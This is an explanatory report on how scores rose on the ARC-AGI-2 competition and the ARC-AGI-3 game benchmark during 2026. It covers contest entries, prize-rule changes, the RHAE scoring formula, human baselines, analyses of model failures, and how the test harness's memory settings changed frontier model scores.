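The artificial puzzles are needed because ARC-AGI-2 has only 1,000 public training tasks, too few to teach a language model how such puzzles work. A program can easily generate more. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* produced over 2.3 million for a model with 200 million parameters, using symmetries, paths traced across the grid, and cellular automata (simple rules that update every cell from its neighbours).

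Training on the hidden task itself is called test-time training. A task has only about three examples, so teams make more by transforming them. Rotating and mirroring a grid gives eight versions, and permuting the nine non-background colours gives up to 362,880 variants of each. In the miniature task from the first section, all three examples have the coloured cell in the left-hand column. After rotation and mirroring, the coloured cell appears in every corner with the same result, so nothing in the examples links the result to the column.

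The trick relies on a person's assumption, a prior in Chollet's terms, that ARC rules still hold when colours or directions change.

Chollet and colleagues count test-time training as a refinement loop. It improves the network's weights the way Poetiq's loop improves a program, so the adjusted network acts as a program for a single task.

NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning 2024 entry, which scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.25 per task. A year of work on the same basic design, with twice the computing power, raised the score eightfold.

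NVARC's result also compared well with those of commercial models. When the competition closed, no commercial model had reached 20% without added software, and Grok 4 had scored 16.0% at about ten times NVARC's cost. Eric Pang's program, which ran Grok 4 in a loop, had scored slightly higher than NVARC, at $3.97 per task. NVARC's lead over unaided commercial models lasted about two weeks, until Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%.

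### Other designs from 2025

For 2025, the ARChitects switched from an ordinary language model to a masked diffusion model. An ordinary language model writes a grid cell by cell from the top left and can't go back to correct a cell. A masked diffusion model starts with the whole answer hidden and uncovers cells in any order. The ARChitects trained one such model, LLaDA-8B, to fill in hidden solutions. They also changed it to track position on a two-dimensional grid instead of in a line of text, and then let it improve its own guesses repeatedly. The model needs the size of the answer beforehand, so the system fails the task if it gets the size wrong.

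Other researchers tried to make the network as small as possible. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won first place in the paper prize, has 7 million parameters, less than 1/500 as many as NVARC's model. It stores a current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the answer and the existing notes, then rewrites the answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

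CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters, starts from random values for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of the examples, an idea close to Chollet's definition of generalization difficulty. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Despite its small size, it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card because all of its training happens during the test. At that rate, 240 tasks would have taken 80 hours, while the contest allowed 48 processor-hours.

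Writing programs, the method behind Poetiq's record, did badly inside the limits. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, from Trelis, describes about three months of work on it by two developers, who scored 1.67%, or two tasks, on the semi-private set. They started from SOAR, a system that won the second paper prize and improves a language model by training it on its own attempts to write solutions. SOAR had reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Program-writing loops depend on how good the model's first ideas are. Poetiq used Gemini 3 Pro to propose rules, while the Trelis pair could only use models that fit on Kaggle's processors.

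### From 24% to 91%

ARC Prize announced the results of the 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams in all passed 85%. Across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 tracks, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries.

With 120 tasks, a score near 85% has a standard error of about three points, so a single team just over the threshold might have been lucky. Chen scored six points above it and three other teams also passed it, so luck is a poor explanation for the result as a whole.

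By then the competition was not far behind the commercial models. The first commercial models had reached 85% in spring 2026, about half a year before the competition deadline of 2 November, and GPT-5.6 had passed Chen's score in July, about four months before the deadline.

The cause of the jump is less clear than its size. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's gains, but the passage is mainly about ARC-AGI-3, and Faisal does not name the ARC-AGI-2 winners' base models or hardware. Other evidence from the year favors some explanations over others.

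Better open models probably contributed a lot. The leading ARC-AGI-3 entries in June 2026 ran models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, about seven times the size of NVARC's, and ARC-AGI-2 entrants could use models like these too. Open-weight models had also improved greatly on ARC-AGI-2. A DeepSeek model had scored 78.1% by October, though it may have been too large for the contest machines, and its score was well below Chen's 91.25%. Chen's training or search method must therefore have contributed too, unless Chen found a stronger open model that ARC Prize had not tested.

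Combining different kinds of system also raised scores. Case and Danger built AlexNot, which uses no neural network and searches for short programs that explain a task's examples. Alone, it solved 16 of the public evaluation tasks (13.33%) at a cost of $0.000035 each. It needed less than five minutes for all 240 contest tasks, so Case and Danger used the rest of the 12 hours to run NVARC's published system. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's system had finished at 24.03% on the private set the year before. The gain suggests that the two methods solve partly different tasks. ARC's scoring favours such pairs because a team can use one of its two attempts for each method.

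Under the open-source rule, NVARC's winning 2025 entry was free for everyone to use as a component in 2026, just as the ARChitects' 2024 entry had been for NVARC.

More computing power may also have helped. If ARC Prize raised the hardware limit for 2026, as it had for 2025, some of the gain came from using more compute per task. The 91.25% accuracy would still stand, but it would be less impressive as an efficiency result.

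Another 2026 result points to better learning methods. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, beating NVARC's winning score with about a fiftieth of the parameters.

### What "winning the Grand Prize" meant

Several news reports, including EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), attributed the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize to Chen's score. That would have been correct under the 2025 rules, but ARC Prize redefined the Grand Prize twice in 2026.

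| Rules as of | Grand Prize | What earned it | Separate bonus for reaching 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | $700,000 | A score of at least 85%, shared by up to five teams | None |
| 19 March 2026 | $425,000 | The highest score, whatever it was | $200,000 |
| 19 June 2026 | $275,000 | The best-rated write-up | $150,000 |

The earliest 2026 version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explained that ARC Prize would now pay the Grand Prize to the top score even if nobody reached 85%, because this was to be the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. The other places would share $75,000.

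By 19 June, the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had spread the same $700,000 more widely. Eight progress prizes, from $75,000 down to $15,000, totalled $275,000. The Grand Prize would go to the write-up with the highest average from judges on six equally weighted criteria, each marked from 0 to 5, so a team could in principle win it without the highest ARC-AGI-2 score. Only winning the $150,000 bonus would confirm that a team had scored 85%.

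Under the rules, this bonus was for the "first eligible solution", but Faisal reports that the four teams above 85% shared it. ARC Prize scores every final entry on the private set after the deadline, so it would have been hard to tell which team passed 85% first.

Chen's reported winnings of about $450,000 fit the June version. First place on score ($75,000), the write-up prize ($275,000), a quarter of the bonus ($37,500) and second place on ARC-AGI-3 ($15,000) add up to $402,500, and paper awards could supply the rest. Without the write-up prize, Chen would have needed more than $320,000 in paper awards. The write-up prize is the more likely explanation, although ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* did set aside $450,000 that year, including $375,000 for papers rated above 4.5. It received 708 papers, compared with 90 in 2025.

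These details affect how to interpret forecasts about the Grand Prize. A 2025 forecast that the prize would go unclaimed for years was a prediction that reaching 85% accuracy on a small budget would take years. By the summer of 2026, "Grand Prize" referred to a prize that was almost certain to be paid.

### The ARC-AGI-3 competition

ARC Prize kept a Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 that depends only on the score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%, and the prize carries over to the next year if nobody wins it. Another $75,000 went to the five highest scores, and $75,000 went to the best open-source entries at two milestones, on 30 June and 30 September.

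Winning the ARC-AGI-3 prize requires a score of 100%. This is much stricter than the 85% required on ARC-AGI-2, because an agent has to match the human baseline on every level of every game.

Tufa Labs won the June milestone with The Duck, which ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 27 gigabytes, more than one L4 can hold but well within the memory of four. The Duck turns the game into a programming problem by storing its state in Python variables and having the model repeatedly write and run a few lines of code, make a move and check the result. The model can view the board as an image or as a grid of characters, and it can zoom in on a region. A game can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so The Duck keeps deleting its oldest messages, leaving only its instructions and recent history.

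The runners-up, Reki and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, both used Gemma-4-31B. Their systems show the model pictures of the board and ask for the next move in a fixed format. Reki's also includes hand-written rules, such as one that prioritises clicking small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons.

According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and to the model's ability to read images. The team's hand-built tools made the results worse, and the model did better when it improvised. Murad also got his best run after switching off all the software he had added for generating and choosing between moves. At least in June, small teams had much more to gain from waiting for the next open model than from building this kind of software.

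Tufa Labs also won the final competition, with 72.56%, and Chen came second. No one won the Grand Prize. That autumn, the best commercial models scored about 80% in ARC Prize's standard setup, though on a different hidden set of games.

### Did efficiency need new science?

The 2026 results test a judgement that ARC Prize published in its results post of 5 December 2025 and repeated in its technical report of 19 January 2026. ARC Prize argued that, for grid puzzles, closing the accuracy gap to the Grand Prize had become mainly a matter of engineering, but closing the efficiency gap still depended on "fundamental science and new ideas". At the time, the best verified system scored 54% at about $30 per task, and the best system within the limits scored 24% at $0.20 per task.

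The judgement was largely right about accuracy. Commercial models reached 85% within about five months and, like their predecessors, were reasoning systems.

The claim about efficiency held up less well. Ten months after the report was published, four teams had submitted systems that scored above 85% within the contest's limits, so either the new science was developed very quickly or it wasn't necessary.

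The second explanation seems more likely. If one team had made a scientific discovery and kept it secret until the deadline, only that team would have passed 85%, perhaps by a wide margin. Four teams passed together, which suggests shared causes, such as stronger open models and the published code of earlier winners. Falling prices also support this explanation. The lowest cost of scoring about 85% fell from $13.62 per task in February 2026 to $1.87 in the spring, with no announced change of method, and a further ninefold drop was enough to reach $0.21. Chen's system may still contain an important new idea, and the open-source rule means other researchers can look for it.

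A defender of ARC Prize's judgement could reply that dollars per task are the wrong measure of efficiency. Chollet's definition concerns learning from little prior knowledge and practice, but the contest limits neither. A system that has practised on millions of artificial puzzles can cost very little to run on the contest tasks.

Models trained on limited practice data still score much lower. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on the public puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, with no synthetic data. It matched the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1 but reached only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark far from solved as a test of learning from few examples. The 76-million-parameter model that scored 35.69% narrowed the gap if it was trained on similarly little data.

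On this reading, the science that ARC Prize asked for is still missing. But ARC Prize's claim was about the Grand Prize, which required 85% accuracy within a limit on hardware and hours. Small teams met both conditions far sooner than the claim implied. Both 2026 versions of ARC Prize's rules had provided for carrying the 85% bonus over to 2027 if no one won it.

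## How did ARC-AGI-3 scores rise from under 1% to about 80%?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. By November, the best score in the same test setup was about 80%. Most of the rise came within three months. At the start of June, Claude Opus 4.8 held the record at 1.5%, and on 2 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

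These scores all come from ARC Prize's *Standard harness*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. In the Standard harness, every model plays through the same interface and keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. ARC Prize also uses a *Provider Adapter harness*, which keeps a model's hidden reasoning between moves. Scores with that harness are much higher, reaching 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

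### From moves to a score

Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) starts with single levels. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the foundation ranks the people who finished a level by how many moves they took and picks the one in the middle. With an even number of people, it picks the slower of the middle two. That person's count is the human baseline, *h*. If a model finishes the level in *a* moves, its level score is

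$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero.

Suppose four people finish a level in 14, 18, 20 and 31 moves. The baseline is the third-best result, 20 moves. A model that takes 25 moves scores (20/25)² = 64%. With 40 moves it scores 25%, and with 100 moves 4%. A model that takes 18 moves would score 123%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. Without the squaring, 40 moves would score 50%.

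Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If the model finishes the first *k* levels, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. A model that finishes four of a game's five levels can't score above 10/15, or 66.7%, on that game. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

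Completing only the first level of a game adds little to a model's score. In one run published by ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the public game ka59 in 37 moves, got no further, and scored 2.04% for the game. The game has seven levels, so the first carries 1/28 of the weight, or 3.6%. Opus received 57% of that, which implies a human baseline of about 28 moves, since (28/37)² = 0.57. Across the 25 public games, which have between six and ten levels, a model that played every first level as well as a person and completed no others would score about 3.5%, well above the launch models' scores.

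The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a slightly different formula, which caps the ratio before squaring it and so allows scores of up to 132% on a level. The formula above matches the official scorer's version, as given in *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness that shows models the games as images.

ARC Prize also stops a run once a model has used five times the baseline on a level, because full runs can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4%. But a stopped model also can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight, so the rule could hurt a model that is slow to understand a game but then plays it well.

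### The April revision

Scoring was stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*) and no level could earn more than 100%.

ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026, mainly because a baseline set by one very good run partly measured luck. In at least one level, an early choice that a player had to make blindly could rule out the shortest route. The old cap also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the combined effect of the changes at about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. That is trivial near the top of the scale, but every model was then scoring around half a point, so small differences between scores from before and after the changes mean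 little.

Since the revision, a model no longer has to match the baseline on every level to get a perfect score. In a five-level game, a model that earns 115% on each of the first four levels can take almost 20% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%.

### How good were the human players?

The baselines come from tests that ARC Prize held several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. Its pages give the number of participants as 458, 486 or about 500. They were members of the public, not selected for any skill, and nobody told them that the games had anything to do with AI. Each session lasted 90 minutes and covered about nine games. Participants had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and could restart a level but not return to a finished one. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

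ARC Prize recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, 135 of which made it into the benchmark. It discarded sessions in which people rushed through with little effort, and it didn't count sessions of 30 moves or fewer as attempts.

In the data that ARC Prize released, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. This affects the human baseline because ARC Prize calculates it only from people who completed the level. On the last level of bp35, the "median" player is the slower of the two who finished.

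An average participant would therefore score well below 100%. For five public games, each played by ten people, ARC Prize lists how many levels every player completed. If all of them had matched the baseline on every level they finished, their average score would have been 67% across the five games and 46% on one of them, ft09. The true averages must be lower, since many players were slower than the baseline. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was probably close to what an ordinary participant would have scored, although the semi-private games may be easier or harder than the public ones.

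### The record in the Standard harness

The table lists the main semi-private scores. ARC Prize published a run cost for only some of them.

| Date (2026) | Model | Reasoning setting | Score | Run cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | — | 0.1% | — |
| March | GPT-5.4 | High | 0.2% | — |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | — | 0.4% | — |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Max | 0.5% | — |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | — | 0.18% | — |
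| Spring | GPT-5.5 | — | 0.43% | — |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | — | 1.5% | Over $10,000 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | 7.8% | — |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | High | 30.2% | — |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | — | 79% or 81.2% | — |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | — | 70.3% | — |

Sources disagree about Claude Fable 5.2's score. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79%, but 81.2% is also in circulation. The 2.2-point difference is worth little more than one game out of 55. ARC Prize's official list of results doesn't settle the matter, because it gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, apparently from whichever harness produced the best result, and it lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ARC Prize's announcement, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*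 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The official list shows 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but part of that rise comes from this change of harness. On the same harness, the rise was from 30.2% to 62.7%.

A score from 55 games is also less precise than one from 120 grid tasks. If a model either mastered a game or failed it completely, a score near 60% would have a standard error of six to seven points. Partial scores make the real error somewhat smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of less than eight points over GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence of progress between September and November, but the rise over the summer is too large for noise to plausibly explain.

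ARC-AGI-2 scores would not have predicted the order of these models on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored two points higher than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but only about a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-3. In November, the small open-weight model Inkling 2 Small reached 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model could be very good at finding the rule behind a few examples and still be almost unable to learn a game by playing it.

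The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the July score of 7.8% scandalous for a model that was excellent at programming and mathematics, and found it incredible both for being so good and for being so bad. Fifteen days later, Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high.

### What a run cost

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 1.5% run exceeded the $10,000 testing limit and that the foundation would set a maximum cost per game from then on. ARC Prize also changed the standing instruction to models, which now explicitly tells them they can pass notes to their next turn. Earlier models were tested with the old wording, so part of Opus 4.8's small lead over them may come from the new prompt.

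By September, the old limit had clearly gone. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists six runs with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Score | Run cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| X-High | 59.3% | $37,317 |
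| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

More reasoning usually raised the cost on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 the setting with the most reasoning was both the cheapest and the most accurate. The likely reason is that a game takes many requests, at least one for every move. A model that reasons carefully before moving costs more per request but needs fewer requests, because it spends less time wandering around a level it hasn't understood. ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

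### Three errors in 160 runs

In the spring, ARC Prize staff tried to find out why models were failing. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, they collected 160 recorded runs of the two models on public games and wrote down a correct strategy for each game. They then had AI coding assistants compare the models' written reasoning with those strategies, checked the findings by hand, and found three recurring errors.

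The most common failure was noticing what a move did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had found that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%. In cn04, Opus found the right kind of move, rotating a piece and then placing it, but pursued the wrong goal. It tried to make whole shapes overlap, and later treated changes in the top row as a sign of progress.

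The models also repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the maze with the key and the door, as the brick-breaking game Breakout. It built a complete theory of the game from a superficial likeness, then used its moves to test things that had no effect. ARC Prize had designed the games to resemble nothing in particular, which probably made this error more likely and more damaging.

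The third error appeared after a success. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 in 37 moves, relying on the mistaken belief that a click teleported the active character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until the run ended. In ar25, a game with mirrored movement, Opus understood the first level by its fourth move. On the second level it discovered at move 227 that the mirror line could move, but then drifted into invented rules about punching holes.

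The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and follow it, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas and was more likely to include the right one, but did not commit to any. In ar25, for example, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The study is limited as evidence because ARC Prize doesn't report how often each error occurred. Also, GPT-5.5's reasoning isn't visible in normal tests, so the foundation examined it in a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking, which may have encouraged the long lists of ideas.

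*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that a model given a board as thousands of numbers struggles mainly to see what is on it. Its subtitle is "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had rejected perception as the limiting factor because models with the right outside software could solve some games from the same frames. The failure study partly supports that rejection, since Opus 4.7 often described the effect of a move correctly and went wrong afterwards. But the distinction between perception and planning isn't entirely sharp, because a model can register every changed cell and still fail to group the cells into the things that matter. The next models improved at that grouping.

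### Notes that work like a model of the game

In its post on the 1.5% score, ARC Prize observed that Opus 4.8 treated the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures. Opus 4.8 did well on early levels. Claude Opus 5 went further in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections by itself, which ARC Prize had not seen an AI model do before. Such an equation gives the position of a mirrored object. If the mirror is at column *m*, an object at column *x* has its image at column 2*m* − *x*. A model with this equation can plan a whole route without testing each step. Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten.

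GPT-6 Astra wrote the densest notes. In the game s5i5, the player changes the length of coloured parts and rotates a hub by clicking controls. One of Astra's notes began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which records the level, the hub's rotation and the length of one part (8 and 14 are colour numbers). A plan followed, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another note listed the cell that triggers each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a different game, Astra kept a turn counter and recorded the player's position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

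Short notes matter especially in the Standard harness, where a model has no other memory. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so a model that kept every frame would soon run out of room for text. A line of Astra's shorthand takes up almost no space and keeps the facts needed for the next move. It also helps prevent some of the earlier errors, because Astra writes what a control does ("rotate" next to a coordinate) and, in the plan beside it, why to use it now.

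Astra did something similar with code when it played a maze game with guards in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets a model write and run programs. It first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game. Opus 4.7 had no such check when it carried its teleport theory into the second level of ka59. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of model and tools, because the human participants had neither code nor notepaper.

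Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the result as a vindication of symbolic world models, which are explicit representations of objects and rules that a system can reason with. He had campaigned for them for nearly a decade. He also said the key question was how robust the ability is, and that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. The replays can't settle either point. They show that Astra wrote such representations in its notes and won, but a model's notes may not contain everything it used to choose a move.

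### Did people stay more efficient?

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize hypothesised that action efficiency would still separate people from AI, because a model might need many more exploratory moves than a person even when it solved a game.

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a preview competition with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small image-processing network that learned during play which moves would change the screen. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had reached. Both explored as much of a game as possible in the hope of finding a win, which takes many moves. Frontier models also wasted moves when they made any progress. Opus 4.7 scored 0.15% on ar25, a game with eight levels, which implies that it took about four times the baseline number of moves on the first level, even though it had recognised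 the mirror by its fourth move.

GPT-6 Astra reversed the relationship. At its Max setting in the Provider Adapter harness, it took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity by ARC Prize's own measure. It now describes the behaviour of frontier models as closer to all-or-nothing, because they make no progress until they understand the mechanics and then generally use about as few moves as a person. The original expectation still holds for brute-force methods.

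The comparison favours models in one respect. ARC Prize paid participants $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a person almost no effort, while Astra could reason at length before every move without affecting its score. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how people like to play rather than how much they need to see before they understand a game. The comparison also disadvantages models, because the baseline includes only people who finished the level. On balance, the finding that Astra doesn't need more exploration than people looks secure, but the claim that it needs only half as much is weaker.

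RHAE barely reflects how far a model beats the human baseline. A model reaches the 115% cap by taking about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, so one that takes half as many moves earns the same level score. The squared penalty was meant to separate systems that solve games efficiently from those that waste moves. If frontier models rarely waste many moves, their scores mostly measure how many levels they can solve.

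### Why the climb looked so sudden

Levels come in a fixed order, and a model that fails one never sees the next. A small gain in reliability on each level can therefore produce a large gain in the score. A simplified calculation shows by how much. Take a game with seven levels, and suppose a model has the same chance *p* of mastering each level it reaches and plays every mastered level exactly as efficiently as the baseline. Its average score is then

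$$\frac{1\cdot p+2\cdot p^2+\dots+7\cdot p^7}{28}$$

Working backwards from the Standard-harness record gives these chances:

| Model | Score | Implied chance of mastering each level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 1.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 95% |

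On this calculation, the jump from 30.2% to 62.7% took a smaller gain per level than either of the two steps before it, although it looks like the biggest step in the record. The chance of failing a level fell by half or more from GPT-5.6 to Opus 5 and from Opus 5 to Astra, then by nearly half from Astra to Fable 5.2.

These percentages are rough. Later levels are harder than earlier ones, and the weak models wasted moves, so they must have finished more levels than the calculation implies. The general pattern doesn't depend on those details. Between March and June, the official record rose by only one percentage point, while the implied chance of mastering a level doubled. That summer, the number of levels each model finished would have been a better early warning than its RHAE score.

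## Why does the test setup change a model's score so much?

GPT-6 Astra played the same hidden games in two of ARC Prize's test setups and scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. The main difference between the setups was what the model could remember from one move to the next. Players learn the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by trying moves, so a model that forgets the rules it has worked out has to keep relearning them.

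### What a model remembers between moves

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), each move in the Standard harness goes through four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the standing instruction, a record of earlier boards and moves, and the current board, all as text.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that names one move. For a click, the reply includes two coordinates between 0 and 63. The model can add notes.
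3. The harness makes the move and adds the reply and the new board to the record.
4. The harness discards the private reasoning, and the next move begins.

OpenAI found that the harness deleted the oldest messages from the record once its text passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, and each takes at least one character, so at most 42 boards fit. Claude Opus 4.7 used 37 moves on the first level of ka59. At that pace, the harness starts deleting boards from the first level early in the second.

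In ls20, the maze with the key and the door, a model might notice that the purple dots at the top shrink with every step, conclude that they are energy, plan a short route to the key and reply "up". On its next move it can see the earlier boards and the word "up", but not the conclusion or the plan, so it has to work them out again. It could avoid this by writing them in its reply, but OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept from one turn to the next, so they have presumably had little practice at doing that.

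The Provider Adapter harness changes two things. The model's private reasoning stays available on later moves, although ARC Prize can't read it. When the conversation gets too long, the company's software replaces the older part with a summary (OpenAI calls this *compaction*) instead of deleting it. The model still gets no code tools and no information about the game beyond what it sees on the board.

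### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI tested these settings in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in graph theory, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's staff reviewed its ARC-AGI-3 attempts and saw that it thought for a long time before each move and made little progress.

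They then ran the model at its Max setting on the 25 public games, once in ARC Prize's official harness and once through OpenAI's own interface with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, as they are in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The length limit stayed almost the same, at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much output. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. Its score was still below the average human tester's, which OpenAI estimated at 48% from ARC Prize's logs.

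OpenAI had an interest in this result, since its post also recommends the interface to developers. The headline figures combine the two settings, so they don't show how much each contributed. But ARC Prize found gaps at least as large in its own tests about five weeks later.

The experiment also casts doubt on ARC Prize's earlier explanation for scores below 1%. ARC Prize had attributed them to mistakes in the models' reasoning, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported, but the harness may have caused some of those mistakes. GPT-5.5 kept proposing theories of a game without committing to one, as a player might if they couldn't remember which theories had already failed. The harness can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-6 Astra later did well under the same restrictions.

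### The same model in both harnesses

Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses. The table combines its figures with those that Faisal gives for the later models.

| Model | Release (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% (presumed) |
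| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The four models score within 2.5 points of one another with the adapter but are about 30 points apart in the Standard harness. The order also changes, as GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness. The score used for Fable 5.2 with the adapter is presumed to come from that setup, because ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness.

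The gaps look so large partly because small gains on each level compound. In the previous section's simplified calculation, applied to a game with seven levels, Gemini 4 Argon's score of 49.8% corresponds to mastering about 86% of the levels it reaches, and its score of 97.5% to mastering about 99.5%. A gain of 13 or 14 points per level raises the benchmark score by nearly 48 points.

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at all six reasoning settings with the adapter. The table sets those results beside the Standard ones:

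| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| X-High | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

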